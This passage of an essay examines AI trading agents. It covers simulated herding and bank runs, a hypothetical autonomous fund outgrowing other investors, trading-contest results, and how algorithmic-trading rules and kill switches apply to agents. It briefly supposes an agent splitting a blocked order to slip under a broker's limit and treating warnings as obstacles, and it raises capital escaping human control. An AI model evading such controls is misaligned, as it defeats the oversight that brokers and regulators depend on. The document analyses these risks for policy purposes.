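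The mutual fund in which the language models stayed calm was quite different from the bank in which they panicked. The fund's investors made one decision and had the exact payout for every outcome. The bank's depositors decided repeatedly with incomplete information, and each could see the bank weakening as others left. A depositor that at first trusted the others to stay therefore had many chances to switch to withdrawing.

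AI traders that share a model do not always make the same trade. Thirty copies of R1 with the same instructions sometimes made different choices, but only when theory gave no single answer. When one action was clearly best, all 30 took it. A supervisor who measured how often such agents agree on quiet days could therefore underestimate how often they would make the same trade after clearly bad news.

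Models given the same instructions can also trade very differently. In a live contest described in Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*, one model placed 158 trades and another 1,418.

Differences in information can keep AI investors from all making the same trade. When Anand and colleagues gave each investor a slightly different estimate of θ, the language models all settled on the same rule of redeeming if their estimate fell below a certain threshold. With θ at 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed, entirely because their estimates differed. The Q-learners still redeemed too often, but some now stayed, which prevented a full run. Funds that buy the same data from the same supplier would lose this protection.

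The wording of a prompt can change what language models choose even when the pay-offs stay the same. When Anand and colleagues removed every mention of investors and funds and called the two choices A and B, fewer models chose the equivalent of redeeming. They suspect that financial language brings out a caution the models learned in training, though they did not test this. If they are right, the wording of a fund's mandate could affect how its agent behaves in a crisis in ways the mandate's author did not intend.

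### Project Logos

In June, the Bank for International Settlements launched *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and the Bundesbank. Language models will act as portfolio managers in a simulated market, and researchers will compare their decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules. Most of the other experiments lack this comparison, which is useful because funds with simple rules can already cause a fire sale without AI.

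The researchers want to find out how the models interpret information, what makes them buy or sell together and how they respond to limits on what they may do. According to a poster for BIS's *Project Logos*, they will also study how the models behave under stress and test ways to change that behaviour.

The BIS has promised a report on the project's first working version, but there appear to be no published results as of early December 2026. The project deals with how managers divide money between investments, so it may reveal more about joint selling than about bank runs or collusion.

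### From a simulated market to a real one

A simulation can show that something is possible and what causes it. Anand and colleagues could change the risk of default while holding everything else constant, which no central bank could do in a real market. But we can't learn from their simulation how often a real fund would face the same conditions, because the experimenter chooses them.

Training time is a particular problem for the Q-learning results. A fund that made one decision each trading day would need about 2,000 years to complete 500,000 rounds. Trading firms can shorten this by training their programs in a simulated market or by trading many times a second. But a program trained in a simulation may have to relearn its strategy when real rivals behave differently, and those rivals may change their own strategies before it has finished.

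The language models have the opposite problem, because they may have been trained on descriptions of the game. Their training text probably includes much of what economists have written about bank runs and trading experiments over several decades. Some copies of R1 explicitly identified the type of game when they received separate estimates of θ. Anand and colleagues reply that models which merely recalled a known solution would not have disagreed so much in the other version. Even so, the results may not carry over to a real crisis, which rarely resembles a textbook exercise.

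Hansen and Lee also used older models (Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro), all far behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models may reason better about when to follow others, but that would not necessarily prevent a run. If everyone else is about to withdraw their money from a fragile bank, it is sensible for each depositor to do the same.

There is some evidence from outside the laboratory that pricing programs can reduce competition. Stephanie Assad and three other economists studied German petrol stations and found that profit margins rose in places with two competing stations after both appeared to have adopted pricing software. Petrol stations display their prices and face the same few rivals every day, whereas a large stock market has thousands of anonymous traders. If AI traders learn to punish one another, they will probably do so in thinly traded assets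 with only a few specialists.

Comparable evidence on AI agents in financial markets may take years to collect. Human traders think their AI replacements are a long way off because agents might go rogue and personal relationships still matter in the business (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). Even with plenty of real trades to study, economists would find it hard to tell traders who copy one another from traders who happen to have the same information, as Hansen and Lee point out.

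Most of these experiments also use one kind of AI at a time, while real markets will mix people, programs that follow fixed rules, reinforcement learners and language models. Anand and colleagues want regulators to collect data on which kinds of AI market participants use and how firms train them. Without this data, nobody can tell which of the simulations a particular market resembles.

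## Could an autonomous fund outgrow other investors?

The fear that capital could escape human control depends on a fund being able to grow a few percentage points a year faster than other wealth for a very long time. A fund could do this by earning higher returns than other investors or by spending less of what it earns. High returns are hard to sustain because a large fund struggles to find enough good investments. Spending less takes no skill, but two famous attempts to make money grow for generations fell far short of expectations.

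### Why returns fall with size

A large order pushes up the price before the buyer has finished buying. A common rule of thumb, which Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, uses to charge AI agents for trades in a simulated market, puts this cost at:

σ√(Q/V)

Here σ is the size of a typical daily move in the share's price, Q is the size of the order and V is the amount that normally trades in a day. If σ is 2%, an order for 1% of the day's trading costs 0.2%, and an order for 25% costs 1%. An agent that correctly judges the share to be 1% too cheap would therefore keep four fifths of the gain on the small order and none of it on the large one.

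Rivals also reduce a fund's gains by copying its strategies. The economists David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff studied 97 patterns that academics had found in share returns. After the research was published, trading on these patterns earned 58% less than in the original data. AI agents that make it easier for a fund to discover strategies will make it easier for its rivals too.

Even a strategy that nobody copies can attract too much money. In Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, each manager has some level of skill φ, which is how far the manager would beat the market with a tiny fund. Trading costs C(q) rise faster than the fund's size q, and investors pay a fee f. They keep adding money as long as they expect to beat the market, so the fund grows until:

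φ = C(q)/q + f

For example, a manager might have a skill of 5%, with costs that lower the return by 0.1 percentage points for every $1 billion in the fund.

| Size of the fund | Lead over the market before fees | Yearly gain over the market |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 4.9% | $49 million |
| $10 billion | 4% | $400 million |
| $25 billion | 2.5% | $625 million |
| $40 billion | 1% | $400 million |
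| $50 billion | None | None |

If the fee is 1%, investors stop adding money when the fund reaches $40 billion, because the fee then equals the fund's entire extra return. The manager is skilled and earns $400 million a year, but investors do no better than they would in an index fund, which holds every share in an index.

Investors can only guess at a manager's skill from past returns. After a good year they raise their estimate, by a lot if the fund is new and by less if it has a long record. In the example, each extra percentage point of estimated skill brings in another $10 billion, which removes the extra return investors had hoped for.

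An autonomous fund that reinvests its own profits can refuse outside money, but it faces the same trading costs. It would do best to trade $25 billion actively and put the rest in an index fund. Its gain over the market would then stay at $625 million a year, however large the fund grew. That is 2.5% of a $25 billion fund but about 0.06% of a $1 trillion fund, so its lead would no longer compound.

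Thousands of agents might find more strategies than a human firm could, which would raise this ceiling. The model also covers only gains from picking securities. A fund that built factories or invented products would face different limits.

Economists disagree about how quickly size hurts returns. *How Much Does Size Erode Mutual Fund Performance?* compared funds whose returns fell just above or below the cut-off for a better Morningstar rating. The better-rated funds attracted more money, but there was little evidence that their returns suffered. A better rating makes a fund only somewhat larger, though, so the study is weak evidence about a fund that might own a tenth of the world's assets. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that Berk and Green's model mishandles funds that are not at their optimal size.

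### The fund that stayed small

Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund is the best-known case of computers beating the market for decades. Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm puts the fund's average return after fees at about 39% a year from 1988 to 2018. At that rate, $10 billion would grow to $500 trillion, roughly all the world's wealth, in 33 years.

Simons believed the algorithms would stop working if Medallion grew too large, according to Fortune (2024). He closed the fund to new money in 1993, removed outside investors in 2005 and paid out the profits every year, which kept it at around $10 billion. Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) puts the fund at only $3.5 billion, but also says it pays out nearly all its profits to stay nimble. Simons also raised fees to 5% of assets and 44% of profits, so much of the gain went to the firm rather than its investors, as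 Berk and Green would predict.

Renaissance also ran funds for outsiders. In 2020 Medallion gained 76%, while two of the outside funds had lost about 23% and 34% by late December, according to Institutional Investor. One year is weak evidence, and the funds used different strategies, but the firm could not simply give everyone Medallion's returns.

Medallion shows that a fund of limited size can far outperform other investors for decades. If the fund had kept its profits, it would have had to invest them elsewhere, probably at much lower returns.

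### When the best forecasters end up with the money

The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied whether markets gradually move wealth to the people who forecast best, mainly in papers published in 1992 and 2006.

Suppose two investors bet against each other on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. One knows this, and the other thinks the coin is fair. Each divides their money to match their beliefs, so the first puts 60% on heads and the second puts 50%. When the coin lands heads, the ratio of the accurate investor's wealth to the other's rises by 20%, and when it lands tails, the ratio falls by 20%. Over many bets, the ratio grows by about 2% per bet. If the accurate investor starts with 1% of the money, they will typically have half of it after about 230 bets.

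Saving matters too. In a simple version of the model, an investor's long-run success depends on:

ln(s) − D

Here s is the share of wealth an investor keeps after spending each period, and D measures how far their beliefs are from the true odds. D is zero for the accurate investor and about 0.02 for the one who thinks the coin is fair. The investor with the highest score eventually owns almost all the wealth. If the accurate investor keeps 95% and the other keeps 98%, their scores are −0.051 and −0.040, so the worse forecaster wins. An autonomous fund that spends nothing could therefore outgrow better forecasters who spend more.

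The result depends on the strong assumptions that people can bet on every event that affects them and that the economy's total resources stay within fixed bounds. Blume and Easley found that if some bets are unavailable, an accurate forecaster can lose to an optimist, who may save more because they expect high returns. Their result also describes what happens if trading continues for ever, but most funds and governments last for a much shorter time.

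To keep beating the market, an autonomous fund also needs other investors to keep picking shares badly. Investors in index funds own a little of every company and earn the market's average return, so the fund gains nothing at their expense. As the people who pick badly lose money or switch to index funds, the fund has less to win.

### What AI traders have earned

AI agents have shown little sign of such an advantage in public trading contests. In late 2025 the technology startup Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks. Four lost money, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. ChatGPT lost 63%, and the six together lost 28%.

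Alibaba's Qwen3 Max won with a gain of 22%, and DeepSeek made 5%. A week before the end, both had doubled their money. Asianet Newsable's *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Max Tops Crypto Trading Challenge Against Five AI Models* reported Nof1's own warning that the results might be luck.

Nof1 then ran four two-week contests in American technology shares, one of them with high leverage. Eight AI systems started each contest with $10,000 each. They lost about a third of the money overall, and only six of the 32 results were profitable, Business Standard reported. The blogger Jim Moran tracked 11 such contests run by various organisers. Each contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two.

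*When Agents Trade* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. In two months of live trading, one agent trading Tesla shares did better than simply holding them, with a Sharpe ratio of 6.47. The Sharpe ratio is the return above that on cash, divided by how much the return varies, and its long-run figure for the American share market is around 0.4. A ratio as high as 6.47, from one agent trading one share for two months, probably reflects luck as well as any skill.

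*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test with customers' own money. It followed 3,505 accounts in which an AI model traded 12 joke cryptocurrencies for 21 days in February and March 2026. Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit. Each trade cost 2.3% in fees. The agents also often made similar trades, and about 45% of active accounts bought one particular coin within a single hour.

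The same company also ran a service from June 2026 in which most accounts used simulated money. In one week in August, 15% of its 117 active agents made a profit, compared with 53% of human traders on the exchange whose prices it used. The humans came from a leaderboard, which may have favoured successful traders. The agents also managed risk badly. Their median leverage was 5 in both calm and volatile markets, so the most volatile positions were about six times as likely to be forcibly closed as the calmest.

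### Skill, risk and luck

An AI-built portfolio can beat an index fund simply by taking more risk. Starting in August 2025, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan collected daily stock recommendations from several leading models for *AI Managed Household Portfolios* (2026). They found that the models favoured large companies that were in the news and whose shares had been rising.

*AI managed household portfolios*, a summary of the study, reports that the portfolios beat the S&P 500 by 1.7 percentage points over six months. However, their average beta was 1.6, so they tended to rise by about 16% when the market rose by 10%, and to fall correspondingly further when it fell. Compared with shares of similar size, price and recent performance, their lead was only 0.6 points, too little to rule out chance. ChatGPT 5.0 put 18–20% of its portfolio in a single company, Nvidia.

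*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an account trading with simulated money gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, compared with 14.4% for an S&P 500 fund. The account fell as much as 26.8% below its previous peak, while the index fund fell at most 6.3%. If the account had held the same shares with leverage of 4, that fall would have wiped it out. The system included AI analysts, but during this period the account ran on fixed rules that mostly bought shares that had recently done well, so its gain is not evidence that AI can pick shares.

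Wang tried to separate skill from luck by replaying old markets and showing the models each headline only after its publication. In 91 runs, six small and medium-sized models traded 56 large American shares in 2020, 2022 and 2026. Between January and mid-November 2026, the models' average returns ranged from −0.6% to 8.1%, while an S&P 500 fund returned 12.1%. The models took less risk than the fund because they held a lot of cash. After Wang adjusted for this and for the types of share they held, they trailed by an average of 2.3% a year, and no single run showed a significant advantage.

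The models also lost less than the index when it fell in 2022. But in the crash of 2020 they cut their shares from 69% of the portfolio at the market's peak to 14% at its lowest point, and then missed much of the recovery.

A similar test on Chinese shares shows that a model can beat the index without being good at picking shares. According to Klement's *AI cannot pick stocks*, five of the ten models tested at Tsinghua University beat the index, and the best made 85% against the index's 37%. But after the researchers removed the effect of the types of share each model held, nine models had lost money through their choice of shares and the tenth had gained 0.2%.

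None of this rules out a small but lasting advantage. In Wang's tests, a year's result was uncertain by about 7 percentage points. A lead of 2 points a year would matter over centuries, but with that much noise it would take about 50 years of results to distinguish it from luck.

Public tests may also miss the best agents. In a blog post quoted by Business Standard, the former hedge fund data scientist Alexander Izydorczyk wrote that people whose agents make money will keep quiet for a while, because successful trading pays better than publicity. Press interviews can have the opposite bias. Dean Ahrens, the young options trader, said in the Hindustan Times report that he had turned $3,000 into $8,000 in a few months, but people whose agents lost everything have less reason to talk.

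Hedge funds provide a longer record. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026) covers 7,896 American hedge funds between 2005 and 2024. Before 2017, those that used AI to predict prices or generate trading signals beat the others by about half a percentage point a month, or six points a year. Since then, they have had no clear lead. Even the funds that adopted AI early lost their advantage, as one would expect if rivals had caught up.

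These funds held about $12 billion in 2024, and people may still approve the trades in many of them. The study also found that their returns moved together less than those of other funds, so the funds copying one another may not fully explain the decline. Most of the evidence also predates the strongest models of late 2026, which may trade better. But rivals can buy the same models, so a fund that trades better than earlier ones may still not beat its competitors.

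### Two fortunes left to grow

People worried about fortunes that could grow on their own long before computers. Peter Thellusson, a merchant in England, died in 1797, leaving land and more than £600,000. His will ordered his trustees to reinvest the income until every child, grandchild and great-grandchild alive at his death had died. One estimate put the eventual fortune at over £14 million, an enormous sum at the time.

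Parliament responded in 1800 with a law that generally stopped people from accumulating income for more than 21 years after their death. It did not apply to Thellusson's will, which the courts upheld. The fund would have had to grow by about 5.5% a year to reach £14 million by 1856, when the last of the chosen relatives died. The heirs received little more than Thellusson had left, because decades of legal and other expenses had used up most of the growth. A further lawsuit over who should inherit lasted until 1859.

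Benjamin Franklin had a more public-spirited plan, leaving £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to lend to young tradesmen at 5% interest. He calculated that each gift would grow to £131,000 in a century. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another century, by which time it would have about £4 million, or roughly $18 million at the exchange rate of his day.

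When the 200 years ended in 1990, Boston had almost $5 million and Philadelphia a little over $2 million. Spending halfway through, which Franklin had allowed for, had cut the final sums by about three quarters. The rest of the shortfall came from lower returns, because some borrowers did not repay and fewer young tradesmen wanted the loans as factories replaced workshops. Boston did better partly because its managers moved much of the money into safer investments.

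Taxes probably did less damage. Franklin's trusts were charitable, and Britain collected income tax in only about half the years that Thellusson's fortune was accumulating.

Both of Franklin's trusts also grew more slowly than the economy, which shows that a fund can become much richer without gaining a larger share of the world's wealth. Boston's money grew about 1,100-fold over the two centuries, while economic historians estimate that America's yearly output grew about 30,000-fold. Even if Boston had spent none of the money halfway through and had earned the same return, its fund would have grown only about 4,500-fold.

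An AI agent might lend more carefully than a city's officials did, and it would have no personal interest in prolonging a lawsuit. But it could not stop heirs from suing or a parliament from changing the law. Parliament limited accumulation within three years of Thellusson's death, when his fortune had barely begun to grow. It could do so because his will was public, but an autonomous fund might keep its plans secret. Parliament has since removed that limit for most new trusts in England and Wales, though not for charities.

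### Growing without beating the market

A manager can also gain control of a large share of the market by attracting savers' money, without earning higher returns than other investors. The three largest index-fund firms, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, have done this with funds that aim only to match the market at a low cost. Managing $1 trillion this way takes little more work than managing $1 billion, so growth lowers the cost per saver instead of reducing returns.

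The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated that the three firms' combined stake in S&P 500 companies rose from an average of about 5% in 1998 to about 20% in 2017. By the end of 2021, the firms together held about 22% of the typical company and cast about 25% of the votes at its annual meeting, because many other shareholders did not vote. In 2019 Bebchuk and Hirst projected that, if the trend continued, the three firms would cast about 34% of votes by 2028 and 41% by 2038.

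Ordinary savers still own nearly all the money and receive the gains. The managers mainly have influence over companies, and people disagree about whether it does harm. One concern is that companies with the same large shareholders have less reason to compete, because a customer won from a rival adds nothing to those shareholders' total profit. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu found in 2018 that this common ownership had raised American air fares by 3–7%. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone later re-examined the evidence and concluded that the result came from the airlines' market shares, not from who owned them.

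The dispute reached the courts in November 2024, when Texas and ten other states sued the three firms, alleging that they had used their stakes in coal companies to reduce output and raise prices. The firms denied it. In August 2025 a federal judge found most of the claims legally plausible and allowed them to proceed, without deciding whether they were true.

Bebchuk and Hirst have a different concern, that index-fund managers do too little to supervise companies. Suppose a manager holds 8% of a $50 billion company and persuades it to make changes that raise its value by 1%. The manager's investors gain $40 million, but with a yearly fee of 0.05%, the manager earns only $20,000 more a year. Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, also law professors, reply that index-fund managers own so much stock that even tiny gains per company give them good reason to vote carefully, and that one piece of research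 can guide votes at many companies.

A few AI managers could grow in the same way if savers found them cheap and convenient. They might have more power than index funds because they could also choose which companies to invest in, while an index fund must buy whatever is in the index. A manager that held a quarter of all shares would struggle to beat the market, since its own choices would largely determine the market's return. But savers who never expected to beat the market would have little reason to leave.

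## What the rules on algorithmic trading require

An autonomous fund can buy and sell shares only by sending orders, usually through a broker to an exchange. In the decade after the Flash Crash of 2010, American and European regulators wrote detailed rules for computer-generated orders. These rules also apply to an AI agent's orders, but most of the duties fall on the broker or trading firm that passes the orders to the exchange.

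The EU's main law on securities trading, the MiFID II directive, sets special rules for algorithmic trading. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, explains what the term covers in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). Under the briefing, an order is algorithmic if a computer chose its timing, price or quantity, even if a person had to approve it. A firm therefore cannot avoid the rules by having an employee approve every trade. Using a tool that only points out opportunities to a human trader does not count as algorithmic trading. The briefing is not binding, but ESMA encourages national regulators to use it in their inspections.

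To see how the rules fit together, suppose an autonomous fund wants to sell 50,000 shares in a large company at about $40 each.

### Testing before the first order

Article 17 of MiFID II requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have effective risk controls and to notify their regulator and the exchange. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, sets out the details. Before launch, a firm must test the algorithm on computers separate from those it trades with. The tests must show that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, works in stressed markets and communicates properly with the exchange. Someone chosen by senior management then approves the launch. The firm must also cap the number of securities the algorithm may trade, the size of its orders and positions, and the number of exchanges it may use.

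Every year the firm has to review its algorithms and check that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and trades in the previous six months. The capacity test does not assess how well an algorithm makes decisions, so an AI agent could pass it and still misread a news story.

No US federal rule on testing is as detailed as this. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, requires brokers to supervise their business. Its *Market Access Rule* page refers them to two notices on algorithms. One, from 2015, recommends practices such as testing new code and having a way to disable an algorithm quickly. The other, from 2016, concerns registration. Brokerage employees who are mainly responsible for designing or significantly changing a trading algorithm must register and pass an exam for securities traders.

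Hedge funds and software companies that do not belong to FINRA are outside this requirement. It also assumes that a person designs the strategy. If an AI agent at a brokerage revised its own strategy, the firm would presumably have to name an employee to take responsibility for the changes.

In 2015, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) proposed regulating futures traders directly. Its proposal, Regulation AT, would have made some firms register, test their algorithms and give the regulator access to their source code. Trading firms objected strongly, particularly to handing over code, and the CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020. It adopted three principles for exchanges instead. An exchange must have rules to prevent and limit disruption from electronic trading, must check every electronic order against risk limits, and must promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions.

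These principles apply to AI agents as written, because they do not depend on how a trader reaches a decision. But they let each exchange decide how much testing to require, and exchanges earn fees from the traders they would be restricting.

### Limits at the broker

The fund's order next goes to its broker, whose computers must check it before it reaches the exchange. In the United States, the Market Access Rule (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010, requires this check. A broker must have controls to reject orders that would take a customer over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also catch likely errors, such as duplicate orders or orders with an unreasonable size or price.

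The rule leaves the figures to the broker. Suppose this broker allows no more than 20,000 shares in one order and no sale more than 5% below the market price. It rejects the order for 50,000 shares. The agent then splits it into three orders of about 16,700 shares each. A broker that checked each order separately would let all three through, but applying the same limit to the total over a few minutes would stop the last two.

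The broker must keep its financial limits under its own "direct and exclusive control", so it cannot let the fund or the fund's agent change them. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

RTS 6 contains similar limits and adds two that suit software. One caps the number of messages an algorithm may send to the exchange. The other switches a strategy off after it has run a set number of times and keeps it off until a designated employee turns it on again. This could stop an agent stuck in a loop.

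A limit works best if the trader cannot override it. ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which stop an order, from soft blocks, which only warn the trader. Firms that trade by algorithm must have hard blocks, and traders should not be able to avoid them by splitting an order into smaller ones.

On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but entered an order worth $444 billion. The bank's hard blocks stopped $255 billion of it. The trader overrode the warnings about the rest, and an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. Share prices fell briefly across Europe, most sharply in the Nordic countries. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million.

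A soft block is a weak control on an AI agent that nobody is watching. The agent may read every warning that a hurried person would skip, but it could also treat a warning as one more obstacle to selling the shares.

### Watching, stopping and recording

Under RTS 6, the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk team that does not report to that trader must both watch it in real time once its orders are in the market. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of unusual activity. Regulators and exchanges must be able to reach the people on duty at any time. The American rule is less specific and requires only that a broker's surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades.

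European firms also need a kill switch. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a firm must be able to immediately withdraw any or all of its outstanding orders from any exchange. To withdraw only some of them, the firm has to know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order. The Market Access Rule does not mention kill switches by name, although American exchanges and brokers commonly have them.

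A kill switch cancels unfilled orders but does not undo completed trades. If a fund has sold 30,000 of its 50,000 shares, pressing the switch leaves it with 20,000 shares and any debts it had before. Someone must then decide what to do with both, so RTS 6 requires firms to plan how they would manage their remaining positions after a shutdown.

Records let investigators reconstruct what happened. American brokers and exchanges report the details of every order, from its creation to its execution or cancellation, to a database called the Consolidated Audit Trail. European investment firms must report which algorithm made an investment decision and which one executed it. They must also record every material change to their trading software, including who made it and who approved it.

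Firms in the EU must also search their own trading for signs of market manipulation. These searches would probably not reveal tacit collusion, because each firm sees only its own orders and those of its clients.

### Pauses at the exchange

At the exchange, the fund's orders are subject to price bands that apply to everyone. Under an American system called Limit Up-Limit Down, a large company's shares, if priced above $3, generally cannot trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $40, nobody can sell below $38. If prices stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The bands are wider for smaller companies and cheaper shares, and for some shares they widen near the end of the day.

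Separate circuit breakers stop trading in all American shares when the S&P 500 falls far enough below its previous close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Effect on trading |
|---|---|
| 7% | Stops for 15 minutes |
| 13% | Stops for 15 minutes |
| 20% | Stops for the rest of the day |

The US stock market's 7% and 13% circuit breakers do not apply after 3:25 p.m. The 7% breaker stopped trading on four days in March 2020, when markets fell at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

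Because the price bands follow recent prices, they restrain sudden falls more than steady ones. If a share drops by 1% a minute, its five-minute average is usually only 2–4% above the current price, so the share could lose a quarter of its value in half an hour without a pause. Very fast falls can also avoid a pause if prices do not stay at the edge of the band for long enough. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, found that Limit Up-Limit Down never paused trading in 300 simulations in which AI agents sold in response to a fake headline.

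Regulators designed these pauses for the regular trading day, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. An agent that also trades at night does so when fewer people are buying and selling.

European exchanges set their own thresholds for halting trading, within legal limits. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), known as RTS 7, also requires them to have their own kill switch, which can cancel a member's unfilled orders in certain circumstances, such as when the member's own systems cannot do so or the orders are mistaken duplicates.

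Since 2015 an American rule called Regulation SCI has required exchanges, clearing houses and some large trading platforms to test their systems, plan for disasters and report serious failures to the SEC. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending the rule to the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The rule also doesn't cover companies that supply AI models to funds, even if thousands of trading agents depend on them.

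### Knight Capital

The first firm the SEC penalised under the Market Access Rule was Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how an error in installing software cost the firm more than $460 million in one morning.

The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012. To take part, Knight rewrote some of the code in its router, software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The new code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had not used since 2003. It also reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

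Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not check whether Power Peg still worked. Knight began installing the new code on its eight servers in stages on 27 July 2012, but a technician missed one server.

When the market opened on 1 August, orders with the reused setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without its counter, the function kept trading after it had filled the orders. Engineers looked for the fault while the system was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

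In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

Several ordinary controls could have prevented the error or limited the damage:

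| Missing control | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| A second person to check the installation | Nobody noticed that one server still had the old code |
| A test of old code after changing it | Power Peg stayed on the servers with no working counter |
| A system for acting on error messages | Staff did not act on 97 emails about Power Peg that arrived before the market opened |
| A comparison of orders entering and leaving the router | The router kept trading after it had filled customers' orders |
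| A price limit that covered these orders | Knight's existing limit did not apply to orders for the opening auction |
| A firm-wide capital limit that blocked new orders | The account receiving the trades had a $2 million limit that could not stop them |
| Automatic warnings about the firm's total exposure | Staff relied on a monitoring screen that showed no limits and ran late under heavy trading |
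| Instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system | Engineers tried to repair the router while it traded |

A cap on the size of each order would have done little, because the average trade was only about 100 shares. The capital limit would probably have helped more than any other missing control. Knight added an average of nearly $2.5 million of unwanted positions every second that morning, so an automatic limit of $2 million would have stopped the router almost immediately. Even an alert after five seconds, as RTS 6 now requires, would have come after about 7,400 trades.

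Knight had also missed an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that problem but did not check whether other systems could send mistaken orders. In its yearly reviews, it did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, and its written description of its controls was incomplete. Its chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied.

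The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million and required it to hire an independent consultant. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The fine was less than 3% of what the accident had cost the firm. Knight survived only because a group of investors put in $400 million within days of the accident, and it merged with a rival the next year.

The case supports the view that existing law can hold someone responsible for what software does, since Knight bore the loss and paid the fine even though nobody at the firm chose those trades. But the Market Access Rule had been in force for about a year and did not prevent them.

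### Britain's rules and how firms follow them

Britain kept RTS 6 when it left the EU. On 21 August 2025 the FCA published a review of how ten firms that trade with their own money apply it. The review introduced no new rules, though Charles Russell Speechlys' *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls* describes it as a strong message to firms. Most of the ten understood their duties, but the FCA found weaknesses in governance, testing, the launch of new algorithms and checks for market abuse, according to Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*.

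The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and the largest investment firms, has its own expectations on algorithmic trading. *Firms urged to act as FCA review reveals shortfalls*, by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, argues that the FCA now in effect expects comparable standards from smaller trading firms.

Reform so far concerns exchanges more than algorithms. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* reports that in July 2026 the FCA proposed moving parts of RTS 7 into its own rulebook and dropping a separate standard on market-making agreements. There appears to be no published proposal to change RTS 6.

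Compliance elsewhere in Europe is uneven too. After the Citigroup accident, ESMA and national regulators found that most firms had limits on orders, but that practices often differed and were not always robust. These were professional firms running mostly conventional software, which is easier to control than an AI agent.

### Registration in India and reporting in China

India regulates the algorithms that retail investors use. Its securities regulator, SEBI, issued rules in February 2025 and phased them in by April 2026. Under these rules, brokers need an exchange's permission for each algorithm they offer to customers. Every order carries a tag that identifies the algorithm, so an exchange can stop one algorithm without blocking the customer's other orders.

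SEBI treats an algorithm as a "black box" if users cannot see or reproduce its logic. Its provider must register as a research analyst and keep a report explaining the strategy. If the logic changes, the provider must register the algorithm again. An AI agent that revised its strategy daily would presumably need a new registration each day, which would make it almost impossible to offer legally.

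Investors who write their own algorithms have more freedom. They need to register an algorithm only if it sends more than 10 orders a second. An agent running on a customer's laptop could in theory send 225,000 orders in a trading day without having to be registered. An agent based on a language model is likely to be too slow to exceed the threshold, which is better suited to catching high-speed traders.

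China's rules focus on who is trading and how. Before starting what Chinese regulators call programme trading, investors must disclose to their broker their accounts, source of money, any borrowing, type of strategy, software and maximum order speed. An account that sends or cancels at least 300 orders in a second, or 20,000 in a day, counts as high-frequency and faces closer supervision and possibly higher fees.

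Chinese exchanges can also act quickly against behaviour they consider disruptive. On 19 February 2024, Lingjun Investment, a quantitative fund manager, sold about 2.57 billion yuan (roughly $360 million) of shares in the first minute of trading. The exchanges barred it from trading for three days.

An agent that changes its strategy would fit more easily into China's system than India's, because investors in China can report a general type of strategy and a maximum speed without describing the exact logic. But a report filed before trading starts gives regulators little information about what the agent will do months later.

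### An algorithm that rewrites itself

Most of these rules rely on a regulated firm running the algorithm, the algorithm staying the same between tests, and trained staff watching it. All three conditions were broadly met at Knight, where the controls failed anyway, but they may not be met at an autonomous fund.

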